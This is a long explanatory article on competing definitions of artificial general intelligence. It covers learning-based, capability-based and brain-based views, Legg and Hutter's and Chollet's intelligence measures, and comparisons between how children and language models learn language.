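# What counts as artificial general intelligence: learning like a human, matching human abilities, or copying the brain

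## Where the term came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with intelligence as broad as a human's. People who use the term disagree about what "as broad" requires. Under learning-based definitions, an AGI must be able to pick up new tasks as a person does, so the test is how well a system acquires new skills. Other definitions are capability-based and count what a system can already do, regardless of how it came to do it. Other researchers look to the brain, either as a design to copy or as a standard to measure against.

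The differences matter because whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition used. In September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought AGI had been reached. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker NVIDIA, then said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and that by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

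### Two coinages

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper deals mostly with molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that assemble things from molecules and can copy themselves, which Gubrud expected to set off an arms race. He thought AI could lead to the same danger, and late in the paper he defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that equal or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such systems might be modelled on the brain but need not be, and they need not be conscious. What mattered was that they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine,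 flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

His argument explains why he emphasized jobs. He wrote that people limit how much a country can manufacture and how large a war it can fight, because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A machine that could do their work would remove that limit, regardless of its internal design. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it seem broader than it was.

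Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, knew nothing of this when he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title a few years later. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, since specialised programs are real AI too, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love it but liked the alternatives less. He dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues date it to 2001. The title evidently changed gradually, because *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter written for the book, gives its forthcoming title as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence".

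In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) define AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. They contrast this with "narrow AI", such as programs that only play chess or only diagnose diseases. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel make learning a condition of any kind of intelligence. They apply this condition to the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller goals and could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. They argue that these were not really general problems, because no learning took place.

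The early definitions already contain three separate ideas: comparison with the brain, usefulness in human jobs, and learning to solve problems unknown when the system was made. The first two come from Gubrud and the third from Goertzel and Pennachin, who rejected the name "human-level intelligence" because people's competence varies so much from task to task that the phrase is hard to apply to a machine designed differently from a person. The two definitions overlap only slightly, because although the systems Gubrud describes acquire knowledge, a system can take in the contents of an intelligence report without gaining a new skill.

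People still use the term AGI for all three ideas, sometimes in altered form. Demis Hassabis, who started the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, thinks of AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* (2026). He uses the brain to stand for a list of abilities, whereas Gubrud's paper used it to stand for a degree of complexity and speed.

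Some of the looseness in the term's definition was probably useful at the time. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that many researchers in the early 2000s hoped to build AGI but hid this for fear of what their peers would think. Earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method. Goertzel wanted a community that kept the two separate, and the conferences that grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, were open to every approach. A loose definition suited those conferences, but it is much less useful for deciding whether someone has built AGI.

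### Generality and level

The word "general" refers to how many kinds of task a system can handle, not how well it handles them. The standard illustration of the difference is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. By contrast, the first large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, were barely articulate, as Musser puts it, but people could ask them for almost anything that words can express.

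Anyone who uses the term AGI has to decide how much of each property to require. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, emphasizes generality and dates AGI to the arrival of language models. He also observes that many people now say "AGI" when they mean what earlier researchers called superintelligence, which refers to a level of capability. Google DeepMind's framework requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general. Two people can therefore agree completely about how a system behaves and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

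Human intelligence is rather uneven, so it doesn't mark a clear point on either scale. Goertzel grants that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and he and Pennachin say the same of people. Much of human intelligence is specialised for situations that recurred in our evolution, such as social life, vision and the control of movement. Most people calculate poorly, and they estimate probabilities badly in abstract problems but much better in familiar social situations. A machine could plausibly have intelligence "as broad as a human's" while being good and bad at different things.

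### How a present-day model is made and tested

Most current arguments about AGI concern language models and the software built on them. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. In the basic form of training, the model receives a passage of text and gives a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts well, which requires a fair amount of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance on examples of helpful answers or on problems with checkable solutions.

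After training stops, the weights usually stay fixed while the model is in use, so a user's correction doesn't change them. The context does change. It consists of the text and other data available to the model while it works, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A model with the rules of an invented card game in its context may play the game quite well, but it generally loses this ability when the rules and the record of play are removed. Definitions of AGI differ on whether this counts as learning.

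People can also adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights through further training on examples of a new task, or by having software fetch relevant documents into its context. In the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to a new one without human redesign. He judges present models excellent at the first but only middling at the second, because a person still picks the instructions, training settings and documents. This criticism is weaker when the surrounding software lets a model search for documents and keep notes by itself.

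That surrounding software is called the harness. It passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions and manages its notes, and it can change results a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the aim and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the test-maker's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings secret and people will use the whole system, not the bare model. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

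ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with humans. If the tasks and their answers were in the training data, a high score may show little more than recall, so careful testers keep their tasks private. A score is also evidence of a wider ability only if the tasks cover that ability. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in attention, social cognition, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and learning. The gap in learning is a problem because many definitions of AGI are based on learning.

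### Four choices

Every definition of AGI settles four things, openly or by default: what to measure, over which tasks, against which humans, and at what threshold.

A definition of AGI can be based on a system's present performance, its learning or its inner structure. OpenAI's definition is based on the work a system can do, while AI researcher François Chollet's is based on how efficiently it learns. People who hope to copy the brain care about structure, at least as a means of building AGI. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and take no position on how it does so.

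A definition must also specify which tasks count. Gubrud had factories and armies in mind, while Goertzel and Pennachin asked only for variety. A definition might cover only jobs that someone can do at a computer, or it might cover every paid occupation, in which case an AGI would need a body that can do physical work such as repairing pipes.

The machine might be compared with the average adult, with trained workers in each trade, or with the best living specialist. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the machine. A definition must still set a threshold, because "human-level" could describe a system above the sample's median in all ten of the mental faculties on their list or one at the 99th percentile in all ten.

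An imaginary case shows how much the choices matter. Suppose an insurer has a system that settles household claims as accurately as its experienced staff, but nobody can teach it anything else. Even if a supervisor explains marine claims to it and corrects its mistakes every day for a year, its marine work stays as bad as it was on the first day. The system can do only one job, so it is narrow by any definition. Now suppose its developers had used the same means to build in every other occupation that existed on the day of its release, but still nobody could teach it anything new.

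This machine is an impressive AGI if AGI is defined by performance in existing occupations, compared with ordinary workers. If the definition is based on learning, the machine fails and ranks below a school leaver who has no trade but could learn most of them. Under a definition based on inner structure, we couldn't classify the machine without examining how it works inside.

The remaining choices can reverse the result even for someone who cares only about performance. If the list of tasks includes learning an unfamiliar job within three months, the machine fails that task, and learning becomes one of the capabilities being tested. (Burnell and colleagues similarly include learning as one of their ten faculties.) The machine then fails overall if every faculty must reach the human level, but it may pass if strength elsewhere can make up for the weakness. The result also depends on which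 humans the machine is compared with. In an occupation invented after its release, it may do no worse than people on their first morning, but far worse than the same people after a few months of practice.

Present-day models are not as helpless as this machine, since they can take in a good deal through their context, but the example isolates the point on which the definitions disagree. An employer with today's work to get done has little reason to care how the machine got its skills. Gubrud's worry about automated arms production would also fully apply, at least until the war required an occupation that nobody had built in. The machine does not qualify under Goertzel and Pennachin's wording, however many occupations it can do, because its developers knew about every problem on the list before they built it.

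## Defining AGI by how efficiently a system learns

Goertzel and Pennachin wanted an AGI to learn to solve problems its makers had not foreseen, but they did not specify how well it had to learn. A person who learns a trade in a year and a machine that needs ten thousand years of simulated practice have both learned the trade. François Chollet's 2019 measure of intelligence quantifies this difference in efficiency. Chollet was partly reacting to an older formula, which scores an agent by its success across every environment that a computer program could describe.

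### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what existing informal definitions had in common and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

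They then expressed this phrase mathematically. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can take this form. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

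The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
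- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the result, adds up the agent's expected rewards after multiplying each by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights ensure that agents that favour simple explanations do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic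 Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it works in only one environment, chess, which is fairly complex. A crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation ranks higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure where a human would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses.

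However, nobody can calculate the score of a real system. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires checking whether any shorter program gives the same result, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Hutter suggest that a tester could instead sample environments at random and weight the results, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test is not straightforward. Complexity also depends slightly on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, and changing it can change which of two agents ranks higher.

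Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not also have to serve as a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They would rather define the concept properly and accept that our tests for it are imperfect. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as theory, but it does little to help someone who has to decide whether a particular machine is an AGI.

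Legg and Hutter's measure, $\Upsilon$, measures achievement and has no term for what the agent knew beforehand or how much computation it uses. They call adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence either "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

An agent that learns slowly still misses rewards while it learns. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. In the final formula, each environment's rewards have a fixed limit, so the environment determines how much an early success is worth. The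 measure therefore partly accounts for how quickly an agent learns from data, as Legg and Hutter point out. But it does not lower an agent's score when its designers built in the right answers.

### How to buy skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, reads Legg and Hutter's phrase as combining skill ("achieving goals") with the ability to adapt ("a wide range of environments"). He thinks AI researchers had mostly measured skill and mistaken it for intelligence.

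The mistake is natural because skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could presumably have used it to learn many other things. We can't infer this about a machine. After Deep Blue's victory, researchers knew how to build a chess champion but had learned little about human thought. Chollet also imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one type of IQ test question and writes a program that uses the method. The program will answer such questions correctly, but only the engineer has used any intelligence.

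Built-in knowledge, or priors, can therefore raise a system's skill, and so can training data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles every new situation by finding the most similar one in its memory and using that response. With enough stored situations, it could play almost perfectly. Everything it does is learned from data, but it is no better than before at handling situations unlike its examples, and adding more examples will not change that. In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time were much like this program. That judgement is now out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), to which Chollet contributed, says that models that reason before answering have some real ability to adapt.

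Chollet concludes that no task, however difficult, can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. A proper measure must account for the knowledge and practice that went into a skill.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system receives examples of a task and feedback, and revises the program. Chollet defines skill as the final program's average score when it runs in new situations without further help from the system. If a neural network learns to play a game, for instance, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

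The main ingredients of Chollet's measure are scope, generalization difficulty, priors and experience. The scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value that reflects how much we care about it. He defines the other three using $H$, his symbol for the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's $K$. $H(a \mid b)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when given $b$.

Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that performs the task well enough in new situations, $Train$ the shortest program that would have been perfect on the training examples, and $IS_0$ the system before it starts training. The generalization difficulty is

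$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid Train, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing, given the simplest rule that fits the training examples and the system as it was before training. If that rule also works on new cases, the difficulty is zero. In Chollet's example, a program must label points on a line. It learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

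Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down, but only 800 when the untrained system is available, the priors are 0.2. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step $t$ of training, added up and expressed as a share of the same total:

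$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

Irrelevant data doesn't count as experience, and neither does information the system has already absorbed. If a fast learner understands everything after ten lessons and a slow one needs another ninety, those ninety count as experience only for the slow learner.

With some of Chollet's subscripts removed, the full formula is:

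$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\omega_T$ is its value and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough. $C$ is a curriculum, or one possible course of training, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a learner that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit. By this measure, a system is intelligent to the extent that it gains valuable skills at tasks that differ from its training, with little knowledge or practice.

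Consider two systems that reliably reach the same skill on one task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first has priors and experience that add up to 0.9, and the second needs only 0.3. Leaving aside the task's value and skill level, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.67, and the second scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3, which is 2.0. An ordinary benchmark would call this a draw, but on Chollet's measure the second system is three times as intelligent. (This is a simplification, because difficulty depends partly on what each system contains at the start. The shared figure of 0.6 is most plausible if both systems began with the same priors, say 0.2, and differed only in needing 0.7 or 0.1 of experience.)

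The formula also gives a score close to zero to the imaginary machine that had every existing occupation built in but could learn nothing else, however well it does the work. The machine contains the solutions from the start, so the generalization difficulty of every task on its list is close to zero.

### Two definitions in words

Chollet's formula produces a score with no natural pass mark, and he describes general intelligence as a spectrum. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, sets a pass mark by using people as the standard. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

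A system could fail to meet this definition because it is unable to learn some human skills or because it needs far more practice than people do. The definition doesn't specify which human to compare it with, and no single person could learn everything that humans have collectively learned. Chollet's original paper suggests a sensible reading, in which a fair comparison requires a system that can learn the same tasks as a typical person, and then measures how efficiently it reaches the skill of a human expert.

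The definition covers any skill, so no single test can show that a system meets it. This is why ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI, even though the model usually needed fewer moves than people in the foundation's latest test.

Ilya Sutskever reached a similar view without a formula. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024 and later started Safe Superintelligence, as *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) recounts. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argues that the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI" but went too far, suggesting a machine that could already do everything. By that standard, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by continuing to learn.

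Sutskever hopes to build "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would not know much at first, but someone could send it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn by trial and error on the job. Patel suggested that this meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Both men were describing superintelligence, so the phrase doesn't establish Sutskever's minimum standard for AGI, but it does show that he, like Chollet, puts the ability to learn ahead of existing skills.

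Sutskever explains the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more so. In Chollet's terms, the second student has reached nearly the same skill with about a hundredth of the practice. The difference matters to Sutskever because he expects the first student's skill to transfer poorly to other work.

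### Measuring priors and experience

Chollet's formula uses the same uncomputable measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system. He also concedes that it would be "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. He proposes comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and testing them on tasks that require only core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, agents, number and geometry that developmental psychologists attribute to infants.

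This is hard to arrange for a language model. Chollet defines priors as whatever the learner contains when it starts the task. What a model absorbed from its training text counts as priors if the finished model is the learner, but the same text counts as experience if the learner is the developer's training procedure. Either way, nobody knows how much of that text is relevant to a given task.

Knowledge that is irrelevant to a task adds little to the priors in the formula, so a model that has read an encyclopaedia is barely penalised on a puzzle that the encyclopaedia doesn't help with. But the puzzle has to be unfamiliar to the model as well as to the tester, and there is evidence that this condition has not been met in practice. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving one of the foundation's older grid puzzles, used the correct colour for each number even though its instructions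 mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The foundation believes that developers had trained models, perhaps unintentionally, on so many similar puzzles that the models hardly needed to adapt.

For its newer test, the foundation counts the moves a system makes in an unfamiliar environment. This is a reasonable measure of experience during the test, and it penalizes blind trial and error. It doesn't measure priors, which the foundation tries to control by designing environments unlike existing games. The count also excludes reasoning and tool use between moves, so a system that thinks for an hour before each move can get the same score as one that moves at once. Legg and Hutter would accept that. Chollet's paper treats computing time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added to the formula, and choosing among them would change which systems look intelligent.

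### The limits of human scope

Chollet gives examples of how specialised human intelligence is. People are very good at finding the shortest route that visits a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They are good at puzzles that involve fitting shapes together in two dimensions, but they manage less well in three and hardly at all in four.

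One could object that a definition based on human skills measures resemblance to people rather than intelligence. A machine that learned four-dimensional geometry easily but table manners slowly would get little credit for the geometry. Legg and Hutter avoided this problem by including every environment that a program can describe, and they present their measure's complete lack of human focus as a strength.

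Chollet replies that every measure needs a scope. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A learner can do well only by making assumptions that suit some problems more than others. Legg and Hutter also have to choose, since they weight environments by simplicity and need a reference machine to measure it. Chollet thinks human tasks are the only scope we can sensibly assess for now, and that trying to build general intelligence in an absolute sense is a mistake.

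Chollet's reply seems right about AGI, because the term refers to intelligence as broad as a human's, but it is less convincing as an account of intelligence in general. It also leaves open how much each task should count, which he admits is subjective. Two people could use his formula correctly and rank the same pair of systems differently because one values mathematics more and the other conversation.

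### Slow learners that already know the job

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether efficient learning is what we should care about. A system that learned very slowly but already knew nearly everything might change the world as much as Sutskever's eager teenager. *ARC-AGI-3* largely accepts this. It states that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly during training, and it predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

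The foundation replies that someone has to provide that knowledge and those checks for each new field, which is expensive and sometimes impractical. The people who do this supply some of the adaptability that the model lacks. Chollet likewise accepts measuring skill when we only want a machine to do the task exactly as specified, but he objects when the machine will have to deal with situations its makers did not plan for. How much this matters depends on how fast work changes and how cheaply developers can retrain a model when it does.

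Defining intelligence as efficient learning also fits poorly with ordinary language, since we often call people intelligent because of how well they understand things, without asking how long it took them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six definitions, including one based on learning efficiency, and prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Chollet can accept much of this, because he offers his definition as a guide for research and does not claim it is the only true one. It should be judged mainly by whether it leads to better tests and systems.

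Machines can also make up for slow learning in a way that people can't. Patel points out that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned. He had in mind copies that learn as well as people do, but the point also applies to worse learners. Suppose a system needs 100 times as much practice as a person to master a job, but runs as 1,000 copies that share everything perfectly. It would master the job in a tenth of the time, despite learning far less efficiently. This works only when the copies have enough different experience to learn from. A thousand copies can practise bookkeeping on a thousand sets of accounts, but in the first week of a new epidemic they would all be studying the same few patients.

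## The comparison with how a child learns

People who define AGI by learning often point to children, who learn language, games and eventually a trade after hearing a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. They argue from this that far more efficient learning is possible, and sometimes also that the way to build an AGI is to build something like a child and teach it. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, although the size of the difference depends on what we count, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

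### Turing's child machine

The advice to build a machine that learns like a child is older than the term AGI. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write the program by hand, so he suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be quicker. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easy to program. He also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

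Language models fit half of this picture. The program that trains one is short, and the model starts out blank, with random numbers for weights. But its training has turned out to be thousands of times longer than a child's education.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued instead that children already have what they called "start-up software", a basic grasp of how objects move and of what other people want. Children then build on this by working out what causes what and by combining familiar parts into new ideas.

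The best-known example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network trained on the equivalent of 924 hours of play, nearly 500 times as much as the professional gamer it was compared with, and still scored less than a tenth as much. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while the network would have needed retraining. That network is now about ten years old, and current models can work out unfamiliar games in few moves. But they have already been trained on much of the internet, so much of the extra practice they need compared with a person now happens before they start the game.

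### What infants seem to know already

Lake and his colleagues relied on research into core knowledge, which some developmental psychologists, most prominently Elizabeth Spelke, believe is innate. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at a scene. Babies lose interest in a scene they have seen many times and tend to look longer at something that surprises them.

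In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies were bored with it. They then put a box in its path. Sometimes the screen stopped at the box, and sometimes a trick let it swing all the way through the space where the box should have been. The babies looked longer at the impossible swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times. The researchers concluded that the babies remembered the box after the screen hid it and expected it to stop the screen.

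Karen Wynn tested infants' understanding of number in a similar way in 1992. Five-month-olds saw a doll on a stage before a screen hid it and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two.

These results are striking but don't settle what is innate. Critics have suggested simpler explanations for the longer looks, such as a preference for familiar sights or for more movement. The infants could also have learned something in their first five months. When a rod moves back and forth behind a block that hides its middle, four-month-olds later behave as if they had seen one whole rod, but newborns behave as if they had seen two pieces. At least that part of our understanding of objects seems to develop in the first few months after birth. Some theories therefore hold that infants are born with a brain that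 learns such notions quickly, rather than with the notions themselves.

### Counting words and counting bytes

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) compared how much language people and models receive. A child in a talkative environment hears up to about a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech gets about 100,000. Over 60 months, that adds up to between about 6 million and 60 million words by age five. To estimate an adult's total, Frank added two or three books a week over 10 to 15 years. Models' training sets are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

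| Learner | Language received |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old who hears a great deal | 60 million words |
| Well-read 20-year-old | 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1 trillion tokens |

Chinchilla's training set was therefore about 2,500 times the well-read adult's total and more than 160,000 times that of the five-year-old who hears little speech. Tokens are slightly shorter than words on average, but the difference doesn't matter at this scale. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate of 12 million words a year, that comes to about 1.1 trillion words, so the two estimates agree. Several newer models were trained on over ten times as much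 text.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did a different sum in 2024. He counted the data that reaches a child's brain through the eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the capacity of the two optic nerves at about 20 million bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

A large language model of the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token. By this count, the child has received over 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun used this comparison to argue that text alone contains too little information for a machine to reach human-level intelligence.

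Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they point in different directions because Frank counts only language, while LeCun counts every signal from the eye, most of which is nearly identical to the signal a moment earlier. LeCun argues that this repetition helps, because a system can learn by predicting one part of what it sees from another. That seems true up to a point, but the thousandth hour in the same kitchen presumably teaches a child less than the first. Chollet's measure would count only information that is relevant and new. Nobody knows how much useful information a byte of sight contains, but if it were about one fifty-eighth as much as a byte of text, the child and the model would have received the same amount.

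Children who are born blind receive none of the visual data that LeCun counts, yet they still become fluent speakers. This suggests that visual data isn't the main reason children need so few words. The other senses may still matter, since blind children can touch and hear, and people talk to them about what they are doing. Frank lists innate knowledge, the senses in general, and conversation in which the child takes part as possible reasons. He adds that some of the apparent gap may come from giving children easier tests with more help.

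### A model with a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, held annually since 2023, tests language models trained on amounts of language closer to what a child experiences. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in the other. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the winners and some related experiments. It puts a five-year-old's experience at about 50 million words, between the two limits, and cites evidence that children of that age handle grammar much as adults do.

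The usual test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ on one point of grammar, such as "the keys to the shed are missing" and "the keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best entry in the review, GPT-BERT from 2024, reached 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%.

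Models do much worse, though, on the constructions that linguists have argued about most. To turn "the girl who is laughing can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can" to the front and leave "is" alone, although "is" comes first. Children rarely hear sentences that would teach them this directly, which is why Noam Chomsky argued that they must be born with some knowledge of grammar. On a benchmark of such cases, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% overall and barely beat guessing on questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't refute Chomsky's argument, but don't confirm it either.

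The comparison also favors the models more than the word limits suggest. The rules now allow ten passes through the data, whereas a child hears most sentences once. A model in the larger track can therefore read a billion words, over twice Frank's figure for a well-read adult. The first two editions had no limit on passes, on the grounds that people can return to their memories of what they heard. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't restrict computation.

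The winners also don't learn from especially childlike material. Entrants may choose their own text, and transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the text used to train GPT-BERT. This is probably not a serious flaw, because childlike speech seems to make little consistent difference. A version of GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same score on BLiMP as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which describes a collection of childlike material in 45 languages, cites a similar result for English, French and German.

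Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn in different ways, since a good model of a child ought to benefit from a child's input. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Adults in some societies, such as the Tsimane of Bolivia, rarely speak directly to young children, so children may not depend on that kind of speech as much as English-speaking researchers once assumed. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* took a different approach, limiting GPT-2 in ways meant to resemble a child's mind and experience. The model's output still didn't sound like a child's.

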